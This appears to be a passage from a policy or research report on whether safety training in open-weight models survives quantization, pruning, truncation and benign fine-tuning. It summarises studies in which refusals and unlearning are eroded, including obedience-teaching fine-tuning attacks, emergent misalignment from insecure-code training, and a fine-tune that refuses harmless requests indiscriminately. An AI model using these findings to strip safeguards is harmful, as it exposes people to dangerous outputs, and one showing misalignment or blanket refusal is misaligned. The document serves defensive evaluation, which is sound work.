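| Description of Modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer plans to make | The class $C$ and budget $b$ |
| Modification Protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand | The scores $H$ and $U$ and the limits $h$ and $u$ |
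| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | The reasons for choosing those limits |

The guidance isn't binding, but the plans have a basis in statute. If a manufacturer doesn't follow its authorised plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped.

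Open-weight models differ from both precedents because the original developer doesn't control the release of modified versions. A medical manufacturer makes the changes itself and can decide not to release a retrained version that misses the acceptance criteria, whereas Alibaba can't control what Jackrong or VIDRAFT uploads. CERRE also points out that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. An open-weight developer can still follow the precedents in listing changes and setting criteria in advance, but it can't promise that anyone will apply those criteria to later versions.

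### Measuring change, and the limits of prediction

The EU also has to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied this question for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, though their views are not the Commission's. Their paper, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, proposes two direct ways to measure how far a modification has changed a model's behaviour.

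The first compares capability profiles. Testers score the original and the modified model on several broad abilities, then add up the differences:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \right|$$

where $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's score on ability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's. This distance has a useful property for chains of modifications. If every change pushes each ability in the same direction, the distances for the separate steps add up to the distance for the whole chain. A limit on the total would then catch a series of small changes that each look acceptable.

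The second compares answers to individual questions. Testers give both models a multiple-choice test and record the probability that each assigns to each option. They then calculate

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. This measure can pick up narrow changes that a broad profile misses, but it depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new.

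In a survival requirement, Pacchiardi and colleagues' two measures are better suited to the usefulness condition, and neither can replace a harmfulness score. A modifier could remove a model's refusals without affecting its ability in science or mathematics, and the model's capability profile would barely change. The researchers recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave that problem to later work.

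They also consider whether a provider could meet its obligations before release by calculating how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model. They know of no technique that can do this and are "sceptical" that one will appear soon. They argue that, with deep learning, no one can in general guarantee what training on new data will do before seeing the data.

Theoretical work on resisting harmful training hasn't removed this difficulty. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) tries to slow harmful training by reshaping the loss, the error that training reduces. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step of ordinary gradient descent at the best fixed step size multiplies the distance to the solution by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ in the worst case. Halving the distance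 then takes about 4 steps when $\kappa = 10$ and about 347 when $\kappa = 1{,}000$. The analysis covers only a linear model whose attacker trains one linear layer on top, so it is at most a first step toward a guaranteed budget. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published in November 2026, found that even with a high condition number, harmful training can still make fast progress if the loss is steep near the released weights.

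### Tested claims in place of guarantees

Without such bounds, a developer can still report what it tested. Let $S$ be the modifications the testers tried, out of all those in class $C$ within budget $b$. Counting only models that stay useful,

$$\max_{T \in S} H(T(M)) \ \le \ \sup_{T \in C,\ \mathrm{cost}(T) \le b} H(T(M))$$

The worst result found in testing can't be worse than the true worst case, but it may be much less severe. One failure therefore disproves a survival requirement, but passing tests can't prove it unless they cover every modification in the class.

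A developer can test some modifications exhaustively. If it limits its claim to six particular quantized files, for example, it can build and test all six. It can't do this for fine-tuning, because there is no limit to the possible datasets, so it should describe the evidence instead: "In 200 fine-tuning runs of up to 1,000 steps, on these ten datasets and across this range of settings, the most harmful model that was still useful answered 19% of the harmful requests." This claim (the numbers are invented) is less reassuring than "safe under fine-tuning", but another tester can repeat the work and look for a worse case.

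Random sampling supports a somewhat broader claim about benign modifications. If testers draw 60 fine-tunes at random from a defined pool and all 60 pass, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the pool would fail. This calculation does not apply to attackers, because they look for the failures on purpose.

Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise recommend experiments that systematically vary the strength of each common type of modification across several models and measure the change in behaviour. Their example is quantizing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits. If the strength reliably predicted the change, regulators could set a threshold on the strength alone. That threshold might not hold for models outside the experiments, so a developer relying on it should check it on its own model.

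A tested claim also needs a date and a rule for correcting it. If someone later finds a modification within the stated class and budget that breaks the limit, the developer should withdraw or narrow the claim, even though it can no longer recall the weights.

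## Quantization, pruning and truncation

People who compress a model usually don't mean to touch its safety, but rounding or removing weights can still change which requests it refuses.

### Rounding to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a grid. The number of bits sets how many points the grid has: 16 at 4 bits and 256 at 8. In the simplest scheme, the software takes a group of weights, finds the largest absolute value in it, and sets the step between neighbouring points to

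$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. The step is therefore max/8 at 4 bits and max/128 at 8 bits, which makes the 8-bit grid sixteen times finer.

Suppose safety training moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.418. On a grid with a step of 0.02, both values round to 0.42 and the change disappears. On a grid sixteen times finer, with a step of 0.00125, they round to 0.4125 and 0.4175, so most of the change survives. If training moved every weight by a similarly small amount, coarse rounding would seem to restore the model from before the safety training.

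Rounding can erase the change to a single weight but still preserve the average change across many weights. The rounding boundaries in this example lie at 0.41, 0.43 and so on. If training moves a weight from 0.426 to 0.432, its rounded value jumps from 0.42 to 0.44, more than three times as far as training moved it. If the weights are spread evenly across the grid, a shift of 0.006 carries 30% of them over a boundary. Each of those jumps by 0.02, so the average change is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, the same as before rounding. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, use this argument to explain why small changes spread over many weights normally survive coarse rounding. When a safeguard does vanish at 4 bits, some other factor must also be involved.

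### Unlearned knowledge that came back

In the best-known case of a lost safeguard, quantization restored much of the knowledge that models had been trained to forget. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels to make them forget that text, then quantized the models. With the methods designed to also keep the model useful, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

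One unlearning method cut the Harry Potter model's score on a test of reproducing the novels word for word from 99.8 to 13.0. The unlearned model scored 12.4 when quantized to 8 bits, but 75.6 when quantized to 4 bits. On the news articles, 4-bit quantization after the same method also raised the model's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep from 23.1 to 45.8, which is consistent with the model having moved back towards its original state. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values more carefully, did no better than plain rounding.

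Zhang and colleagues attributed the return of unlearned knowledge after quantization to small weight changes. Unlearning usually uses a very low learning rate to avoid damaging the model, so the unlearned weights stay close to the originals and round to the same values. The researchers instead used a higher learning rate, only on the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This worked, but it also damaged other abilities. With one unlearning method, the 4-bit model's score for word-for-word recall of the unwanted text fell from 66.0 to 0.0, but the full-precision model's score for knowledge it should have kept fell from 57.0 to 46.1. With another, truthfulness and factual accuracy fell almost to zero.

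Yuan and Yuan have since found a more specific cause, which is partly a software fault. Much public unlearning code stores weights during training in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.412, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.002 apart, but a typical unlearning step is around 0.00001, so rounding returns the weight to its previous value at every step, however long training runs. In the two most widely used unlearning codebases, this froze 83% to 95% of the weights. Only weights very close to zero, where bf16 is much finer, could move, so the changes lacked the even spread that protects small changes. Several 4-bit formats have a wide gap around zero and round most of those weights to the same few values whether or not training had moved them.

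To test this, they changed only how the training code rounded stored weights, making it round up or down at random, with probabilities based on distance, so that tiny steps add up on average. This lowered the score for reproducing forgotten news text after 4-bit quantization from 30.2 to 0.09. The corrected run had forgotten rather too aggressively by then, so they also compared earlier stopping points. At those points, 4-bit quantization raised the score by 24.9 points with the faulty rounding and 2.1 points with the corrected rounding. With the correction, very coarse uncalibrated rounding still brought some text back.

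This makes the 2024 result less alarming, at least for a developer that checks its training code. The code that Yuan and Yuan examined for WMDP, a test of hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, froze between 1% and 22% of the trained weights, so the effect may be weaker for the knowledge that matters most here. Two other recent papers also report success. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing the model's internal representations, kept hazardous knowledge suppressed at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some usefulness at 4. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes training through a LoRA adapter instead. None of this guarantees that unlearning will survive deliberate fine-tuning.

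### Refusals at 8 and 4 bits

Refusal training might suffer in the same way, and some studies report large losses. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. The original Llama complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. Three of the methods also train the model on example conversations, and when those examples were harmless, the resulting 4-bit versions complied with 17% to 42%.

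Those figures seem to come mainly from the accompanying training rather than from rounding. The 8-bit versions were nearly as bad, at 15% to 42%, although their grid is sixteen times finer. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples instead, compliance at 4 bits rose to between 71% and 85%. These methods combine fine-tuning with quantization, so a claim that safety survives quantization alone shouldn't be taken to cover them.

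The fourth method, AWQ, involves no such training. Chen and colleagues tested it under altered sampling settings that made even the unquantized Llama comply 18% to 30% of the time, so the fair baseline is those figures rather than 0.3%. Against that baseline, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama's compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points, depending on the settings, and 8-bit AWQ raised it by 3.4 to 15.9. The 8-bit result is the main evidence I see against treating 8-bit quantization as harmless, though it comes from an old model under unusual settings.

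Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested newer models small enough for phones, vehicles and other local devices. They gave six models the same 100 harmful prompts before and after compression. They report how many refusals each model lost and how many answers changed in total, and the difference is the number of refusals it gained.

| Model | 8 bits: lost / gained | 4 bits: lost / gained | 10% of weights pruned: lost / gained | 20% of weights pruned: lost / gained |
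| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |

At 4 bits, three of the six models refused more often overall, two refused as often as before, and only Gemma refused less. The gained refusals don't fit very well with Li and colleagues' conclusion that compression systematically weakens safeguards, which emphasises the lost refusals. The two Llama models support their claim that larger models hold up better, but Mistral-7B lost more refusals at 4 bits than Gemma-2-2B did.

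The refusal detector was also crude. It counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "sorry" as a refusal, but a harmful answer can contain all of those. Still, a lost refusal matters even if the model gains another elsewhere. If the requirement names specific severe requests that the model must always decline, the relevant column is the one for lost refusals.

### Why the measurements disagree

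Some studies find far bigger effects than these. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Of the eleven 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, seven had refusal rates that fell by 12 to 68 points, while the quality of their text stayed the same or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B. Yet in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points.

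A quantization method that preserves safety well on one model can do badly on another. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to 4 bits. A method called QUIK left Llama's rate of safe answers unchanged at 93% but cut Mistral's from 85% to 76%. Another method, AWQ, lowered Llama's rate by nearly 4 points and Mistral's by less than 2. A study that tested only Llama would therefore have recommended QUIK over AWQ, and testing only Mistral would have reversed that recommendation.

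Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gives the best explanation so far. He tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and specified the main analyses before collecting the data. None of the 8-bit versions showed a significant change in overall rate, although an automatic judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. Verdicts can therefore change that often with no overall loss of safety, and such changes probably account for a good part of what Li and colleagues counted.

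Quantizing to 4 bits affected the models differently. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply started for it, with the rate rising from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the automatic judge. Based on human labels, the increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusals) fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

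Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same. Let $W$ be the original weights and $E$ the error that 4-bit rounding adds to them. He built models with weights

$$W + aE$$

for several values of $a$. At $a = 1$ this is the ordinary 4-bit model, at $a = 0.5$ it has half the rounding error, and at $a = -1$ it has the same error with its sign reversed. He also made versions with the errors shuffled or replaced by random noise of equal size. The shuffled and random versions averaged close to no change. The real error had an effect roughly in proportion to $a$, and reversing it reversed the estimated direction, though neither reversed result was significant by itself.

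The effect of quantization therefore depends on the rounding errors in the particular file. Two 4-bit files of one model contain different errors and may behave differently, even if they are the same size. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model. This also helps explain why published results conflict. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each reduced Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ made it slightly less compliant. The two studies used different software and prompts, and either difference could be enough to produce opposite results.

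Another source of disagreement is that some compressed models have stopped working. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 78% of unsafe requests, up from 57% before compression. But 42% of its replies to those requests were repetitive nonsense, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. A safety requirement that covers only modified models that are still useful would exclude this version. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled rose only from 15% to 19%. When it was quantized with AWQ, that share fell to 11%.

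Small effects also get less attention than large ones. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies changed by between +0.7 and −4.6 points in AWQ and GPTQ versions of models including Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. I think that calibration or training data explains the most dramatic failures, and that the rest depends on the pairing of model and file in a way nobody can yet predict. Going below 4 bits is riskier. Kharinaev and colleagues had linguists label the replies of a 2-bit Llama-3.1-8B and found that unsafe answers had risen from 7% to 13% and garbled ones from under 1% to 6%.

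These studies mostly cover models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not hold for a model a hundred times larger, whose safety could survive these modifications better or worse.

### Pruning and the weights that matter for safety

The usual way to prune a model is to remove its smallest weights, which assumes that small weights do little. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that a model's refusals can depend on a small share of its weights. In such a model, pruning could remove much of the safety without noticeably reducing general ability.

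A newer paper, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the idea from the opposite direction. It identified weights that were unusually active when a model gave unsafe answers, and removed about 3% of all the model's weights on that basis. Mistral-7B's unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 23% to 46%, and its usefulness score fell from 8.1 to 7.1 out of 10. Removing 3% uniformly in a single pass reduced usefulness to 2.7 and left 11% of replies unsafe. The effect of pruning therefore depends at least as much on which weights are removed, and in what order, as on how many.

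The improvement came partly from making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, so it doesn't prove that models keep safety in one place. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers dispute the related claim that safety occupies a small, separable part of the weights, since some work finds that safety and capability can't be cleanly separated.

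The table above has the most direct figures for ordinary pruning. The six models lost between 0 and 9 refusals out of 100 when the smallest 10% of weights were removed, and between 2 and 14 when 20% were removed. Llama-3.2-1B was the worst affected. Going from 10% to 20% raised Qwen-2.5-7B's losses from 2 to 7 but left Mistral-7B's at 7, so extrapolating from one pruning level to another would be unsafe. Some models again gained more refusals than they lost.

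Pruning can also undo unlearning. Faulty bf16 training leaves its changes in the weights nearest zero, so pruning the smallest weights removes those changes. Yuan and Yuan found that pruning restored unlearned material this way.

### Removing layers or experts

These figures don't support claims about truncation, because removing a whole layer changes the input to every later layer, which disturbs the model very differently from rounding each weight slightly. Li and colleagues tested quantization and the pruning of individual weights, and left other lossy changes to future work. They say the security of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses the expert blocks for each piece of text, has been explored considerably less than that of conventional models.

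Inkling, a model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 256 experts per layer. The router picks six of these at a time, and two more are always active. Someone who wants a smaller model might run ordinary text through it, see which experts the router seldom picks, and delete those. If the text contains no harmful requests, any experts that help the model recognise and refuse them could appear unused and be deleted. Whether refusals depend on particular experts needs testing, and the answer may differ between models.

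Modifiers also often retrain a truncated model to repair it, which adds the risks of fine-tuning. A specification should therefore list truncation separately and specify which layers or how many experts the modifier may remove, and whether the safety claim applies before or after repair. The developer has no basis for making that claim about a version it has not tested.

### What a developer can do before release

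The first step is to make the low-bit versions people are likely to use and compare each with the original on the same harmful and harmless prompts. An 8-bit version is a useful extra comparison because it shows how many answers change even when quantization has had no important effect. Checks of general quality can't replace these comparisons. Kadadekar's cases show this, as does the version of Llama-3.2-3B with half the normal rounding error, which was already 5.8 points less compliant although a standard measure of how well it predicts text had barely changed.

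If a quantized version fails, the developer can repair it. Chen and colleagues give the original and quantized models the same prompts, then train the quantized one to prefer the original's answers, updating only the weights that seem most important for safety. For a 4-bit Llama-2-7B made with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized model, this cut harmful compliance from about 42% to 2.4% in 1.2 hours on one graphics card. A standard preference-training method took 3.8 hours to reach the same result. On a version quantized another way, the repair took 1.2 hours and the standard method took 9.6. These runs need little compute by a developer's standards, although a frontier-size model would need far more.

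Another option is to build safety into the calibration. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim et al., 2025) adjusts a model before rounding so that its outputs stay close to those of the safety-trained model and away from those of the base model it was trained from. For a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-centre GPU, this took 26 minutes, compared with 22 for the method it builds on. On a safety test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 before quantization, 57.5 after quantization with the older method and 60.1 with the new one.

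That test, SafetyBench, asks multiple-choice questions about safety and doesn't check whether a model refuses anything. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama-3.1-8B and to a version with its refusals removed. Both scored 73.9, even though human raters judged 91% of the original's answers safe and only 59% of the modified version's. The new calibration may well preserve refusals, but a developer would have to measure them separately.

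Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the model is learning, so that training can compensate for it. It preserves only the behavior that the training data covers. LLM-QAT, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, works this way, and with ordinary chat data it still raised Llama's compliance to 17%. A developer using quantization-aware training for safety should include harmful requests with proper refusals in the data. For unlearning, the developer should also check how many of the trained weights changed, which Yuan and Yuan say adds almost no overhead.

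Finally, the developer can publish its own low-bit versions, so that fewer people need to rely on files of unknown quality. Thinking Machines did this for Inkling. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the full model needs 2 terabytes of graphics memory, while the official version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, needs 600 gigabytes. The smaller Inkling-Small needs 600 gigabytes in full and 180 in NVFP4. Hugging Face calls the larger model's 4-bit version "well-calibrated", which describes how well it reproduces the original in general and is not the result of a refusal test. A developer that wants its official files to support a safety claim should publish a refusal test alongside them.

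Running such a test with 500 replies of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each would cost about $11, before grading. Hugging Face rents a ready-made setup for the 4-bit Inkling-Small at $22 an hour, and it produces about 140 tokens a second for one user, so the replies would take about half an hour. Replies with long reasoning would cost several times more.

People can make their own quantized versions of a model even if the developer releases an official one. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and training models, has already published 1-bit versions of Inkling that are 86% smaller than the original. A developer that wants to make a promise about "4-bit quantization" in general has to test methods besides its own, and its specification needs to list 1-bit versions separately or explicitly exclude them.

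## Fine-tuning for legitimate purposes

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to do a job, such as summarising conversations, writing database queries or answering patients' questions. Their training data contains no harmful requests or answers. Even so, the fine-tuned model often refuses fewer harmful requests than the original. The person who fine-tuned it may not notice, because the model has usually become better at the job.

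### The founding experiment

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over each of three popular datasets, using the officially recommended settings. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

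The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% after LLaVA-Instruct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca.

Safety was consistently weakest on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, so an average over all 11 categories would understate the loss in those four. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further, so a modification budget for fine-tuning should set bounds on learning rate and batch size as well as the number of steps. Extra passes over the data didn't necessarily add to the damage.

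### Why harmless data weakens refusals

The best-supported explanation is that refusal training can appear to succeed while changing little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though that model has had no refusal training. The usual training examples encourage such shallow changes because they almost never show a model starting a harmful answer and then stopping.

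Harmless data can disturb those openings by accident. A chat model learns to begin ordinary replies with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but examples in task datasets often go straight to the answer. The model therefore makes its biggest errors on the first tokens, and training corrects those tokens most. Qi and colleagues suggest that these corrections also disrupt the model's refusal openings. Harmful replies increased early in training, which fits this explanation. More than 600 steps of training on conversation summaries raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 25.5%, but it had already reached 22.1% after ten steps. With database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. If other models behave like this, lowering a budget from 1,000 steps to 100 would make a requirement hardly any easier to meet.

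Another explanation is that safety and the new task depend on some of the same weights. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual model on harmless instructions, and the share of Korean replies that an automatic safety classifier marked unsafe rose by 14.1 points. Random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect, so the direction of the change matters. Fine-tuning for news summarisation improved the summaries but still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

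*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which presents a method for choosing training data, found similar overlap in a medical task. Most of the examples that improved medical answers also pushed the model in directions that affected its truthfulness and social bias. These properties are different from refusal, but the modifier faces the same difficulty.

The overlap is hard to turn into a diagnostic test. Han and Takahashi compared the internal direction associated with refusal in small fine-tuned models and in their originals. The similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among relatives of Llama-3.2-1B, but it was only weakly related to how much a model's scores had fallen. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still identify harmful requests from a fine-tuned model's internal activity. On that account, fine-tuning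 preserves the recognition of harm but weakens its connection to refusal, which may be why some repairs take so little effort.

The form of the data also matters. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) searched harmless datasets for the examples most likely to damage safety. These were mostly lists and maths problems, though the damage varied a lot between random seeds. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions. The model's harmfulness score rose from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 75% after training on 100 explicitly harmful examples. The paper attributes the rise to the examples being so similar that the model overfits to one narrow pattern.

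Fine-tuning data can also teach compliance directly. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that taught a model to see itself as obedient and to agree before answering. None contained anything harmful, yet fine-tuning on them raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 0% to as much as 72.1%. They designed the examples as an attack, but a firm's customer-service transcripts may well teach a milder form of the same compliance.

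These explanations are compatible, and there are others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also lists "elasticity", a model's tendency to revert towards its original training because that training used far more data than its safety training did. None of these explanations yet lets someone predict how much fine-tuning on a particular dataset will reduce a model's safety.

### Adapters and reinforcement learning

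Seth and colleagues tested whether training a small adapter is safer than training every weight. They trained LoRA adapters on harmless data with one fixed recipe and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven tests. The table shows the change in that average in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
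| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code reduced refusals by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B and by almost nothing in Qwen3-4B, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Each figure comes from a single run, but the large differences are unlikely to be noise. Training on maths did little harm here, even though maths problems were among the most damaging examples in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. That study looked for the worst examples, whereas a normal maths dataset contains a broad mix.

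The choice of test matters almost as much as the choice of model. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench, both widely used tests. A survival requirement that specifies only "refusal rate" would allow either figure to be used.

Reinforcement learning may weaken safety less than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct, maintains a model's safety guardrails. One plausible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to match a reference answer token by token, including its opening, while this method scores the model's own answers and so is less likely to change how they begin. The finding may not extend to other rewards. Training that rewards a model for pleasing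 users could easily teach it to stop refusing, so a specification should state what the reward measures.

### What people actually upload

Han and Takahashi used 15 public benchmarks to test models shared on Hugging Face: the eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B.

The Llama models lost 4.9 points of safety on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2. That average includes Meta's own base model, which never had the chat version's safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The Qwen models lost no safety on average, but their scores for answering harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. One of them, fine-tuned to call software functions, scored 18.5 points safer than the original but 29.7 points worse on harmless requests, which looks more like indiscriminate refusal than better judgement.

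The sample isn't representative. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, filtered them by keyword, had a language model score their documentation and then picked from the best-documented ones by hand. People who write good documentation may also train more carefully, which would make the average safety loss too low. But the researchers deliberately included some unsafe models, such as one with its refusals removed, which raises the average. The safety scores were noisy too, since all three automatic judges agreed on only 22% of replies. The study is good evidence that fine-tunes of one model vary enormously, but it can't show how much safety a typical fine-tune loses.

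### Damage outside the training task

Fine-tuning a model on flawed examples of a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The wider effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

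That control suggests the model learns something about the kind of author who would write such code and applies it everywhere. The persona paper tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and identified a set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. Suppressing them during the flawed training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without that training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence for one model, but the general explanation is still contested.

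A modifier with good intentions could cause this by accident, for example by training on old code full of vulnerabilities or on poor financial advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A bank that tested only its assistant's financial answers would see neither change.

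A refusal test can also miss the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals as separate failures, and notes that even the smallest possible LoRA adapter can cause emergent misalignment. It also warns that the measured rate depends on the judge and threshold, and can mix up misalignment with a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore compares each flawed fine-tune with a harmless one of the same kind, and also reports capability, coherence and refusals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven from question to question, so testing a few unrelated questions isn't reliable.

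General tests have the opposite weakness, since they can miss harm in the model's own domain. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on standard harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, the share of replies that relied on attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A modifier therefore needs to test the model both in its own domain and well outside it.

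### What the developer can do before release

A developer can train a model to refuse even after it has started to give a harmful answer. In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer runs for up to 100 tokens and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions so the model would stay useful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after various kinds of harmless fine-tuning.

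| Fine-tuning method | Conversation summaries | Database queries | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary, with a gentle start | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Constrained openings, with a gentle start | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, on the model with deeper refusals | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Gentle start, on the model with deeper refusals | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

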